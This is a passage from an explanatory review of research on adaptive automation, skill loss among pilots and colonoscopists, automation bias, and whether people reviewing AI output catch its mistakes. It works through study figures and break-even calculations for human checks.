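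The estimates may be less exact than they look. All three are multiples of 0.05, and all three intervals extend exactly 0.25 on either side, which would be an odd coincidence for outcomes measured in different ways and probably by different numbers of studies. Johnson's short conference paper doesn't list the 35 studies or report how much their results varied, so other researchers can't check the averages. The direction of the results fits most of the individual experiments, but the sizes are too uncertain for a designer to rely on.

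Johnson also reports that gains were largest with triggers based on the operator's state, and smallest and least consistent with triggers based on performance, but she gives no figures for this comparison. If she is right, the drone experiments, in which tasks shifted when performance fell, may have tested one of the weaker forms of adaptive allocation.

### Letting the operator decide

Most of these experiments compared automatic switching with no switching, but a designer could also let the operator control the switching. Sauer and colleagues compared automatic (adaptive) with operator-controlled (adaptable) switching in experiments published in 2012 and 2013, which Johnson summarises. When stress was low, neither clearly improved performance on the main task. Under high stress, people who controlled the switching worked more actively and felt more confident. People sometimes reported more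 workload, fatigue and anxiety when a drop in performance triggered the switch than when an event triggered it or they controlled it themselves.

Johnson doesn't say how large these differences are. She suggests that people may feel corrected when their own performance triggers the shift. A nurse who loses a task just after making a mistake could easily take it as criticism, even if the software was only meant to help.

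In a 2012 experiment on supervising several vehicles, which O'Hara and Higgins describe, people performed better and felt more confident when they changed the level of automation themselves than when their performance triggered the change. Their workload was also higher, which supports part of Rouse's argument, that asking for help takes effort. In this experiment, though, the effort seems to have been worthwhile.

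In a 2013 experiment with a simulated robot arm, students could change the level of automation themselves, and the system also adjusted it when performance changed. Students could override the automatic changes. Combining the two methods generally produced better performance and lower workload than fixed allocation or either method alone, and students preferred the combination. They preferred making changes themselves to having the system make them, partly because the automatic changes sometimes confused them.

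### The US Army study

Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, tested 24 US Army aviators who averaged about 2,600 flight hours. The aviators did four cockpit-like tasks at once: watching warning lights, answering radio calls, tracking a target and balancing fuel tanks. Software could take over any of these tasks, but it was designed to score only 80 to 85%.

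Each aviator worked for ten minutes in each of four conditions. With voluntary handoffs, a switch changed colour to suggest giving the software a task or taking one back, and the aviator decided whether to do so. With forced handoffs, the software made the change itself. The aviators worked under each arrangement twice, once with and once without a panel that showed their estimated workload and the thresholds for switching.

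The researchers froze the simulation and asked questions to measure situation awareness. The average scores, where 1 is perfect, were:

| | Forced, no panel | Voluntary, no panel | Forced, with panel | Voluntary, with panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | 0.62 | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.60 |
| Comprehension | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.82 |
| Projection | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.54 |

In a study by Vogl and colleagues, voluntary handoffs raised average comprehension from about 0.64 to 0.84, but lowered perception from 0.64 to 0.56 and made no overall difference to projection. Perception may have fallen because deciding whether to accept a suggestion drew attention away from the displays. The results only partly support their conclusion that voluntary handoffs preserve awareness.

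The gain in comprehension may also be smaller than it looks, because one question asked which tasks the software had handled in the previous round. Aviators who had made the changes themselves could answer by remembering their own choices, even if they understood nothing else better.

Voluntary handoffs also raised the average score on the radio task from about 44 to 69, perhaps because pilots could choose to leave the radio to the software. They had no significant effect on workload ratings. The results favour letting experienced pilots decide on handoffs, at least when they have time. But the study didn't test a fixed division of tasks, so it can't show whether either kind of handoff is better than one.

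### Displays that explain the automation

Vogl and colleagues also conclude that the panel increased workload, and they recommend leaving such displays off during demanding flights. Their averages don't support that conclusion. Aviators rated their workload on the NASA-TLX questionnaire at 61.4 without the panel and 61.0 with it. Only two of the ten workload measures differed significantly, and both were better with the panel. Efficiency at handling several tasks rose from about 0.63 to 0.80, and the score for watching warning lights rose from about 65 to 67.

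The researchers put a minus sign in front of these two scores so that a higher number would mean more workload. They then seem to have read the higher numbers recorded without the panel as better performance.

A similar problem affects their claim that aviators were better at projection without the panel. The average projection score was 0.29 without it and 0.63 with it. Comprehension fell slightly with the panel, from about 0.78 to 0.70, mostly in the forced condition. The panel seems to have helped aviators anticipate events but slightly reduced their understanding of the current situation. The study is not good evidence that explaining automation overloads people.

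Evidence from nuclear plants is more favourable to such displays, but only for some kinds of automation. *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019) reports three experiments with licensed crews in full plant simulators. In two of them, crews performed better with new displays that showed the activity of local automatic devices, such as controllers and the interlocks that block unsafe actions. In the third, software carried out whole procedures and had its own displays, and the same benefits did not appear.

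One possible reason is that an operator can easily use the information that an interlock is holding a valve shut. Following software through a long procedure takes more attention, and the crew may not need to know about every step. Johnson recommends that adaptive systems always display the current mode and, if possible, the reason for each change. Showing the mode is a sensible minimum, because people otherwise may not know which tasks are theirs. The case for showing the reason is weaker, and designers should test whether each explanation helps people act differently.

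### Can a system tell when someone is overloaded?

Shifting tasks between a person and an AI based on the person's workload requires a reliable estimate of that workload. *A Systematic Review of Ground Truth Labeling and Prediction for Cognitive Workload* examined 75 studies from 2015 to 2025 that used machine learning to estimate workload. The models were correct about 85.6% of the time for people whose data was used in training, and 80.3% for new people. This drop is fairly small, so individual differences may be less of an obstacle than the errors that remain even for people in the training data.

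An accuracy of 80% is not enough if overload is rare. Suppose a system checks an air traffic controller every minute of an eight-hour shift. She is overloaded for 48 of the 480 minutes, and the system is right 80% of the time whether or not she is overloaded.

| | Overloaded | Not overloaded |
|---|---|---|
| System detects overload | 38 minutes | 86 minutes |
| System detects no overload | 10 minutes | 346 minutes |

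Of the 124 minutes that the system flags as overload, it is wrong about 86, or about 70%. At 85.6% accuracy, it would still be wrong about roughly 60% of the minutes it flags. If every flag shifted a task, most of the shifts would interrupt a controller who was coping well.

The system could wait to help until it had detected overload for two minutes in a row. If its errors in successive minutes were independent, only about a third of its detections would then be wrong, but it would miss about a third of the overloaded minutes. Its errors probably aren't independent, because whatever misleads it in one minute, such as the controller talking or moving around, may continue into the next. Waiting also delays help when the controller needs it.

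Accuracy is hard to judge because researchers cannot measure overload directly. About 28% of the studies in the review trained their models on ratings that people gave afterwards. Such a model learns to predict what people will report, which may differ from whether those people can handle another task.

Only seven of the 75 studies tested a complete system that estimated workload and responded to it while people worked. The US Army researchers calculated workload from the tasks on the screen because they considered it technically infeasible for now to turn raw bodily signals into decisions about automation. Their method is closer to Chu and Rouse's count of waiting events. It can't detect that a particular pilot is tired, but it avoids false alarms of overload caused by a raised heart rate.

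Current estimates are probably good enough for a system that offers help the person can refuse, but they are too unreliable to justify taking tasks away without asking, unless an unnecessary change would do little harm. A system that has to act without consent is easier to justify if it responds to something it can measure directly, as when an aircraft is about to hit the ground.

### From short sessions to long shifts

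Laboratory experiments could make adaptive allocation look better than it would be in daily use. Researchers usually keep participants very busy, so help has plenty of opportunity to improve their performance. The tasks also tend to be self-contained. Someone who takes back the job of identifying targets can start with the next target, but a nurse who takes back a patient needs to know what happened over the past three hours. A mission that lasts a few minutes leaves out most of this catching up.

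The experiments could also understate the benefits. Participants have little time to learn when the system will change the division, whereas staff who used it every day might find the changes predictable. But daily use may also create habits that a two-hour experiment is too short to reveal. Staff may start to rely on the system to rescue them, or learn to behave in ways that trigger a change.

Most participants in the studies O'Hara and Higgins reviewed were students using simplified desktop simulations. The US Army study used experienced professionals, but its longest uninterrupted condition lasted only ten minutes. The 1996 experiment lasted much longer than most and found that monitoring was poor well before an hour had passed. Problems that develop over a whole shift, or over months of use, could be quite different.

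A hospital could learn more from a trial on its own wards. On some shifts, software could take over sepsis screening when sensors showed that the nurses' workload had risen. On others, it could take over for the same number of minutes at preset times, and on the rest it could screen throughout. The hospital would compare missed cases, false alarms and how long nurses needed to catch up after each change. If the preset times worked as well as the sensors, the hospital could use a timetable instead.

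## Do people lose the skills they hand over?

Returning sepsis screening to the nurses on a regular schedule might also keep them in practice, but the experiments on adaptive allocation were far too short to show whether it would. Better evidence comes from pilots and doctors who have worked with automation for months or years, and from experiments on people learning something new.

### Lost skills, missed learning and lower effort

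People can do badly without a machine for different reasons. A nurse who used to screen patients well may get worse after two years of leaving the job to software. A younger colleague who trained after the software arrived may never have learned to screen. A third nurse may still have the skill but look less carefully because she expects the software to catch whatever she misses. If the software broke down, the third nurse might screen well again as soon as she realised she was on her own, but the other two would not.

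| Problem | Comparison that would reveal it |
|---|---|
| Skill loss | The same person's unaided work before and after a period of relying on the machine, with equal effort both times |
| Missed learning | People who learned with the machine and similar people who learned without it |
| Lower effort | The same person's work when she expects help and when she knows that none is coming |

Trifonov and Levit (2026) point out in *The generative paradox* that someone who works well with AI but no better than before without it has not necessarily lost anything. Losing a skill and never learning it also need different remedies. *AI as Teammate* (2026), which deals with medical training, describes skill loss as the simplest problem to fix in principle, because a hospital can bring back the practice that AI displaced. Bringing it back won't be enough for someone who never learned the skill.

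### Airline pilots without their automation

Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator. The pilots had an average of nearly 18,000 flight hours, and all had trained to fly without automation. Only two still practised, at least sometimes, with both the autopilot and the flight director turned off. (The flight director is a display that shows pilots how to move the controls.)

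The pilots' hand-flying was mostly sound. As they approached the airport area, they missed 8% of their assigned speeds by more than 10 knots with the autopilot on, 23% when flying by hand with the flight director, and 15% when flying by hand without it. These differences were not statistically significant. Abandoning a landing was harder, and the pilots missed 38% of their speed targets in one of the two hand-flown conditions.

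The pilots had more trouble with the thinking that goes with flying by hand. The researchers took away the navigation computer and had them use radio beacons instead. All 16 had learned this method but no longer practised it.

| Task | Pilots who made a significant error |
|---|---|
| Tune the equipment to a beacon | 1 of 16 |
| Fly to the beacon | 1 of 16 |
| Set the final course for landing | 4 of 16 |
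| Stay above the minimum height | 3 of 16 |
| Recognise the point for abandoning the landing | 7 of 16 |
| Fly the correct heading afterwards | 6 of 16 |

Nearly all of them could still operate the equipment. Their errors came from losing track of where they were and what they had to do next.

The researchers also disabled the cockpit's failure warnings without telling the pilots, then made some instruments give false readings. The pilots almost always noticed that something was wrong. But when an altimeter was faulty, five of the 16 never checked the other altimeters, and all five strayed from their assigned altitude. When every airspeed reading was false, 15 pilots followed them until the stall warning went off, and eight set it off at least four times.

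Casner and colleagues had no scores from before the pilots came to rely on automation, so these errors don't prove a decline. They describe an older experiment that gives stronger evidence of one. Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer (1971) trained pilots to proficiency, stopped them from flying for four months and tested them again. The pilots had kept their hand-eye skills well but had become much worse at recalling procedures, picturing the aircraft's position and recognising faults. In pilots, reasoning seems to fade faster than the physical skills that Bainbridge predicted operators would lose.

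About every two minutes, an experimenter asked the Boeing 747 pilots what they were thinking about. Pilots whose thoughts drifted from the flight more often also made more navigation errors (a correlation of .56) and set off more stall warnings (.76). Pilots may therefore keep their skills better if they follow the flight closely while the computer navigates. But the study had only 16 pilots, and those whose thoughts drifted more may always have been worse at these tasks.

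### The Polish colonoscopy study

The most discussed evidence about AI comes from Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. They studied 19 doctors at four centres in Poland who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In a colonoscopy, the doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In late 2021 the centres introduced software that marks suspected growths on the screen, and they used it on some days but not others.

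The researchers looked only at colonoscopies done without AI. They compared the three months before the software arrived with the three months after. They left out the first 100 colonoscopies at each centre, while the doctors were getting used to the software.

| Colonoscopies without AI | Before (795) | After (648) |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor found at least one adenoma or cancer | 28.4% | 22.4% |
| Adenomas found per colonoscopy | 0.54 | 0.43 |
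| Advanced adenomas found per colonoscopy | 0.062 | 0.063 |

The detection rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). At the old rate, the doctors would have found growths in about 184 of the 648 later patients, but they found them in only 145. Chance alone would rarely produce such a large fall, and the fall remained after the researchers adjusted for the patients' age, sex and symptoms. A commentary published with the study called it "the first real-world clinical evidence for the phenomenon of deskilling" (quoted in Healthcare in Europe, 2025).

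### Why the cause is uncertain

A before-and-after comparison includes the effects of everything else that changed at the same time. To isolate the effect of AI, researchers would need similar centres that did not introduce it. If *A* is the detection rate at centres with AI and *N* is the rate at centres without it, then

$$\text{effect of AI} \approx (A_{\text{after}}-A_{\text{before}})-(N_{\text{after}}-N_{\text{before}})$$

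The Polish study had no centres without AI for comparison. If the rate at such centres had fallen from 28% to 24% over the same months, AI would account for only two points of the six-point fall. Running the software on only some days doesn't solve this, because the same doctors worked on days with and without it.

Several other things also changed. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on January 1, 2022, so the centres could take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggested that tired or hurried doctors might have found fewer growths. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, noted that the researchers did not report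 how long doctors spent withdrawing the camera, when they do most of their looking. She also found it unclear how patients ended up in the group without AI after the centres began using the software.

With the software on, the doctors found growths in 25.3% of patients, also below the earlier 28.4%, though not significantly. Similar software has raised detection in many randomised trials, so the lower rate suggests that the patients or the workload had changed. Budzyń and colleagues suggest instead that doctors in those trials had already become worse at working without AI, which made the software look more useful than it was. Zhou replies that this is hard to support without checking whether the doctors in each trial had used AI before.

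The fall also varied widely between doctors and centres. The rate fell by 2.9 percentage points among the 14 male doctors, which could easily be chance, and by 15.1 points among the five female doctors. The centre with the highest starting rate, 39.7%, had the largest fall. An unusually good three months is likely to be followed by a more ordinary three months whatever happens in between, and Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this may explain the large falls at the best centres.

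*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) adds that detection of advanced adenomas held steady, which is hard to reconcile with real skill loss. This objection is weaker because advanced adenomas tend to be larger, so doctors might still see them after getting worse at spotting small ones. The average number of all adenomas found fell by about a fifth, though the drop narrowly missed statistical significance.

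Even if AI caused the fall, the doctors may not have lost any skill. They had almost 28 years' experience on average, and Osmani questioned whether three months could undo that. He thought they might have changed their habits instead. Budzyń and colleagues themselves suggest that the doctors became less motivated and less focused. They cite an experiment in which people's eyes moved less across the image when the software was on, and another in which doctors reading mammograms detected less when they expected AI support. Lower effort explains both results better than lost skill does.

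*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues, 2025), a letter about the study, argued that doctors may shift their attention to other parts of the job, such as exposing the whole lining of the bowel. In a reply to this and other letters, the Polish researchers described their work as "hypothesis-generating" and called for rigorous trials.

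### Colonoscopy studies that found no loss

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors in Norway through 5,013 colonoscopies. The doctors worked without detection software, then with it, then without it again. The table shows how often they found a growth at least 5 millimetres across.

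| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group performed significantly better or worse after using AI than before. However, the confidence interval for the experienced doctors doesn't rule out a fall of about five points, which would be nearly as large as the Polish loss. The inexperienced doctors gained about 17 months of experience between the first and last phases, which could have hidden a loss. Three of them performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase.

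Timing may also explain why the results differ. The Polish doctors still had AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may wear off once doctors no longer have the software. That would fit lower effort better than a lost skill, which would usually take practice to recover.

Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, studied a centre in Japan that had AI detection software in half of its examination rooms. Over three years, doctors did not get worse at detecting adenomas without AI. Those who already found adenomas in at least 25% of patients improved, and the others stayed about the same. But doctors may improve over three years anyway, and the study had no comparison group without access to AI. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* also notes that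 the research team included developers of the software.

Doctors' detection rate can stay the same while what they find changes. Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, noted that the Japanese doctors found 31 invasive cancers without the software and 16 with it, in groups of equal size. They suspected that the software distracts doctors with trivial growths. In *Reply to Henry and East*, the Japanese team answered that the numbers were small and that the patients probably differed in ways nobody had measured.

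Training with AI might even help. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared three doctors who had trained with detection software and three who had trained without it. In each doctor's first 1,000 colonoscopies after training, all done without AI, the AI-trained doctors found adenomas in 35.5% of patients and the others in 30.3%. The AI-trained doctors also took about a minute longer per examination, perhaps because they had learned from frequent alerts to look carefully. The study covered 6,000 patients but only six doctors. Even if all three AI-trained doctors had outperformed all three others, that would happen by chance one time in 20.

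### Learning with AI help

Experiments on learners can avoid many of these problems by randomly assigning people to work with or without AI. *Designing Against Deskilling* (Maier, Schwabe and colleagues, 2026) describes one in which high-school students practised mathematics with unrestricted ChatGPT. They scored higher than students without AI during practice, but lower on the exam afterwards. A tutor that gave hints instead of answers largely prevented the harm. The students had not yet mastered the material, so the harm was missed learning rather than lost skill.

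Professionals can miss out on learning too. *Brainrot* (2026) reports an experiment by Shen and Tamkin with 52 novice software engineers, who were learning an unfamiliar programming library (Trifonov and Levit). Those who had AI later understood the concepts less well and were worse at reading and debugging code, and they did not save a significant amount of time (*Brainrot*). Those who used AI more actively seemed to learn more, but they chose how to use it, so they may have been better or keener learners to begin with.

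Trifonov and Levit summarise four experiments with 3,562 people in which AI improved professional writing and other output while people used it. The gains did not consistently last when people worked alone, and they reported more boredom and less motivation. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) describes randomised experiments in which Liu and colleagues found that people gave up sooner and did worse alone after brief AI help with mathematics and reading. Lower effort is a likelier explanation than lost skill, since a few minutes of help can hardly erase a skill.

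Other results are more favourable. *Artificial intelligence in radiology education* describes a small trial in which 12 trainee radiologists learned to classify ultrasound images. Afterwards, those who had studied alone averaged 38, those who had used AI averaged 52, and those who had an expert teacher averaged 54. Trifonov and Levit also cite a carefully designed AI tutor that produced large gains in university physics. How AI gives help therefore seems to matter a great deal.

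Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT in 2023 provides some evidence from ordinary work. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes a study by Kreitmeir and Raschky of 36,000 users of the programming site GitHub. After losing access, less experienced programmers worked faster and wrote better code, while experienced ones were slightly slower on routine tasks. If the less experienced programmers had already lost important skills, the ban should have hurt them. But ChatGPT was much less capable then, and so new that they had had little time to come to depend on it.

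There is little good evidence on experts who use AI for years. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) explains that controlled studies mostly cover students and novices. Records of AI use at work mostly cover skilled people, but they don't show what those people can still do alone. A designer can therefore be fairly confident that AI that gives people answers can stop them from learning, but much less confident about how quickly experts lose what they already know.

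### When the loss matters

Losing a skill often does no harm. Few people need to do long division by hand, and a hospital could let its staff forget how to do a task that a machine does reliably and nobody has to check. Van de Sande and colleagues argue that shifting skills from one task to another becomes unsafe only when an institution fails to preserve what people need when the AI is missing, impaired or wrong.

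If people have to take over only when the machine is unavailable, the harm from lost skill depends on how often that happens, as it does when choosing a degree of automation. Suppose that, compared with before they had the software, doctors find growths in five more patients per 100 when it is on and six fewer when it is off. The hospital does better overall if the software is available in more than about 55% of cases. At 95% availability, the average gain is about 4.5 patients per 100, so the benefit would far outweigh a loss of skill as large as the one in Poland.

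Losing a skill is a greater risk when the machine tends to fail on the hardest cases. A pilot may need navigation skills only once in several years, but that could be in bad weather with a failed instrument.

Skill loss is more serious when a person has to judge the machine's output, because she needs the skill even if the machine never breaks down. A physician who approves the software's diagnosis must be able to recognise a wrong one. She might safely forget how to program the infusion pump if a nurse can do it, but she still needs to know which drugs and doses are dangerous. This makes the results with pilots worrying, because diagnosing faults was one of the skills that seemed to have suffered most.

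### Evidence for the remedies

Yuichi Mori, who worked on both the Polish and the Norwegian studies, told Scientific American that "there is no established solution against deskilling right now." Van de Sande and colleagues recommend scheduling periods of work with the AI turned off and keeping separate records of how well staff do with and without it. The case for regular practice is strongest for skills such as navigation, which faded within four months in the 1971 experiment. Well-learned hand skills seem to need less practice.

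It is unclear how much unaided work people need to keep their skills. In Poland, doctors still performed 47% of their colonoscopies without AI after the software was introduced, but their detection rate fell. If it fell because they made less effort, more days without AI might not have helped. In Japan, doctors also worked both with and without AI, and their unaided detection did not decline over three years. Neither study had a group that used AI all the time, so neither can show whether the unaided work protected anyone's skills.

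Simulators let people practise rare failures safely, and Casner and colleagues cite good evidence that computer-based simulators can maintain skills such as navigation. But the seven pilots who said they practised puzzling instrument readings in their regular training handled the failures no better than the others. The researchers suspect that airlines rehearse the same few familiar faults. The comparison was small and relied on the pilots' own reports, but it is a good reason to vary the failures in training and test people on ones they haven't seen.

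Casner and colleagues also suggest that pilots should monitor automation more actively but, like Bainbridge, they doubt how well people can stay focused on a system that rarely fails.

People could also decide before they see the AI's answer. Trifonov and Levit argue for a version of this in education, where the AI holds back an important step until the learner has tried it, but they have not tested the approach. The mathematics tutor that gave hints provides some indirect support. Maier and colleagues warn that withholding answers can discourage weaker learners, and that other learners may get the answers from a different AI.

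One experiment tested ways to reduce reliance on AI without restricting it. The 704 participants practised fractions and then took a test alone. Most had an AI assistant during practice that gave guidance by default and full answers on request. Some of these saw regular feedback on how much help they had asked for and what this meant for their learning. Others earned 10 points for a correct answer with little or no help but only 1 point if they had asked for the full answer.

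The feedback cut the odds of asking for a full answer by 53% and raised the odds of a correct answer on the test by 51%. Someone who would otherwise have got 60% of the test right would get about 69%. The points had no detectable effect on either outcome. People may therefore rely on AI partly because they don't realise how much it harms their skills, although findings from a single session of fractions may not apply to years of medical practice.

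A nurse could record whether she suspects sepsis before the software shows its assessment. She would practise on every patient, and the hospital could see over time whether her judgment was getting worse. But this would use up much of the time the software was meant to save. She might also try less hard than she would without the software, because she would know its answer was coming next.

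## Do people catch the machine's mistakes?

A nurse can keep all her skills and still approve a wrong answer from the software. Organisations that have a person check an AI's work, sometimes because the law requires it, usually assume that the checker will remove more mistakes than they add. Whether this is true depends on how often the AI is wrong, how many of its mistakes the checker corrects, and how many of its correct answers the checker changes to wrong ones.

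### The break-even point

Suppose the sepsis software makes 30 mistakes in 1,000 cases. A reviewer catches 40% of them, which removes 12. She also overturns 2% of the 970 correct answers, which adds about 19. The hospital ends up with about 37 mistakes, seven more than if nobody had checked.

She therefore adds more mistakes than she corrects, which fails the break-even test from the case for removing the person. She would break even if she caught about 65% of the mistakes, or if she overturned only about 1.2% of the correct answers.

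Yes-or-no questions, such as whether a patient has sepsis, allow a simpler test. When the reviewer overrules the software, one of them is right, so she reduces errors only if she is right more than half the time. This reviewer overrules the software about 31 times and is right in 12. The hospital could find this out by following up those 31 patients, but it still wouldn't know how many of the software's mistakes she had missed.

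The check would still reduce total harm if the mistakes she corrected were, on average, more than about 1.6 times as harmful as the ones she added. A nurse who overrules the software mainly to raise an alarm could be wrong most of the time and still help, because a missed case of sepsis is much worse than a false alarm.

### Complacency and automation bias

People can miss a machine's mistakes because they hardly look, which human factors researchers call complacency. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh studied this in *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (1993), using a flight simulation. Participants tracked a target and managed fuel while software monitored the engines, and they had to step in when the software missed a fault. The software's reliability stayed constant for some participants and alternated between higher and lower for others.

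People noticed only about a third of the software's failures when its reliability was constant, but about four-fifths when its reliability varied. They monitored the software well when that was their only task. Complacency in this experiment therefore came from the combination of competing tasks and constant reliability, which is also found in many hospital wards.

A more reliable machine may also make people less watchful. Onnasch, Ruff and Manzey (*Operators’ Adaption to Unreliability of Alarm Systems*, 2012) used a similar simulation with 65 engineering students. Four groups had an alarm that missed some of the engine faults, and a fifth had no alarm. The last column of the table assumes that people dealt with every fault the alarm reported.

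| Faults the alarm missed | Share of these that people caught | Faults nobody caught, per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 31% | 75% | 79 |
| 25% | 71% | 74 |
| 12.5% | 58% | 53 |
| 6% | 51% | 30 |

The decline in the middle column was not statistically significant. Even if it is real, the fewest faults went undetected with the best alarm, because it left so few for people to catch. It can be sensible to look less often at something that rarely fails. The students with the worst alarm spent as much time watching the engine gauges as those with no alarm, so the alarm saved them very little effort.

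Automation bias is a different problem, because people may look carefully at a case and still follow the machine's wrong advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated how suspicious 50 mammograms looked, with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. The most experienced group rated 82.3% and 45.5% correctly.

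Training people about AI doesn't remove the problem either. In a 2025 trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on AI diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. The researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations for half of the doctors. These doctors scored 73.3%, against 84.9% for the others, a difference of 14 points after adjustment. If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, scores on those cases fell by about 28 points. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of the doctors consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who did was probably larger.

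Both experiments compared wrong advice with right advice, so they can't show whether people would have done better with no advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which wrong AI advice lowered their accuracy significantly below what they had achieved alone.

Results from some other trials are more reassuring. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), pathologists diagnosed lung samples with and without AI. They did worse with it in 0.6% of their assessments, and in 0.2% they followed a wrong AI answer and reached a harmful result. But these are percentages of all assessments, including those in which the AI was right. If the AI was wrong in 2% of them, for example, one in ten of its mistakes would have misled a pathologist.

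*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial with real patients, some of whom talked to a chatbot before seeing a specialist. The researchers could not distinguish the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help from those of doctors who didn't, which suggests that the doctors were not copying its conclusions. But the doctors may have paid the chatbot little attention, so this result doesn't show that they would have caught its mistakes.

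### People, AI and the two together

A reviewer who misses some mistakes might still improve the results overall. The broadest early evidence comes from *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which pooled 370 results from 106 experiments. It distinguished augmentation, in which a person with AI does better than the person alone, from synergy, in which the two together do better than either alone.

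They found augmentation but, on average, no synergy. In terms of Hedges' *g*, the measure Johnson used for adaptive allocation, people with AI scored 0.64 higher than people alone, but 0.23 lower than the better of the two alone. The result depended heavily on which was better. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* reports that combining them produced a gain of 0.46 when the person was better and a loss of 0.54 when the AI was. A person who is better than the AI can apparently make good use of its advice, while a person who is worse tends to make its answers worse.

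This comparison is demanding because the combination has to beat whichever party did better, and in a small experiment luck has probably inflated that party's score slightly. That inflation is unlikely to explain a loss as large as 0.54.

*AutoAnalysis* (2026), an automated update of this work, found much the same with newer AI. People with AI did better than people alone (0.53, from 1,955 results) but worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone (−0.35, from 171 results). Results varied widely between experiments. Fewer than a tenth of the experiments tested the AI alone, so most can't show whether adding a person improves on it.

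Several trials with doctors did test the AI alone. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave some doctors GPT-4 and found no significant improvement in their diagnoses. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* gives the doctors' scores. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, suspected that the doctors hadn't known how to use the model. They built a version that compared its diagnosis with the doctor's, listed the disagreements and criticised both, and tested it with 70 US doctors on the same written cases.

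*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) asked 46 doctors 16 questions each about skin conditions. The doctors first answered alone, then saw the AI's answer with passages from its sources and could change their own answers. The study had no group that reconsidered without AI, so some of the improvement in accuracy may have come from taking a second look.

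| Study | Doctors alone | AI alone | Doctors with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues (medians) | 74% | 92% | 76% |
| Everett and colleagues (averages) | 75% | 87% | 85% if the AI went first, 82% if the doctor did |
| Chanda and colleagues (averages) | 71% | 88% | 83% |

In all three studies, the AI alone scored highest, though its lead over the teams in the trial by Everett and colleagues was not statistically significant. The redesigned system brought doctors much closer to the AI's level than GPT-4 had in the earlier trial, but not above it.

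The AI score in the last row comes from the published counts, which also show what happened in each kind of case:

| First answers | Decisions | Doctor right after seeing the AI's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 473 | 467 |
| Only the AI right | 171 | 110 |
| Only the doctor right | 48 | 31 |
| Neither right | 44 | 0 |
| Total | 736 | 608 |

The AI's advice cut the doctors' errors from 215 to 128, but the doctors failed the break-even test as a check on the AI. They reached the right answer in 31 of the 92 cases the AI got wrong, and a wrong answer in 67 of the 644 cases it got right. In most of those 67 cases, they had been wrong to begin with and didn't change their minds.

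The AI in this study was Llama 4 Scout, an open model that a clinic could run on its own computers. Stronger models did better on the same kind of question, so doctors checking their answers would probably find it even harder to correct as many mistakes as they introduce.

In *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025), 101 US doctors had a harder task, writing treatment plans for cases based on real requests for specialist advice. Doctors with GPT-5.4 wrote better plans than doctors without AI, but still scored below leading models working alone. When they used the model, they exchanged an average of 1.8 messages with it, and they often left out its good suggestions. If they had added all of its suggestions to their own plans, the combined plans would have scored higher than both the plans they wrote and the answers the model gave them.

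Wu and colleagues also found that more than 80% of the AI systems' severe errors were omissions, such as failing to order an important test. Omissions are hard to catch by reading a plan, because everything in the plan may be correct. The reviewer has to work out what the plan should include, which takes much of the time the AI was supposed to save.

Most of these trials used written cases, and *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes that most randomised evidence in the field comes from such cases. A written case gives the doctor and the AI the same information, so the doctor loses one of her main advantages, being able to examine and talk to the patient. The trials are therefore a good guide to how well doctors check an AI's reasoning from a record, but they may underestimate doctors at the bedside.

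### Hurricane forecasts

Weather forecasting offers a test outside the laboratory, because forecasts can soon be checked against the storm. The US National Hurricane Center began using AI models in June 2025, and its specialists still write the official forecast. In the 2025 Atlantic season, Google DeepMind's model predicted storm tracks most accurately and the official forecast came second, according to Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026).

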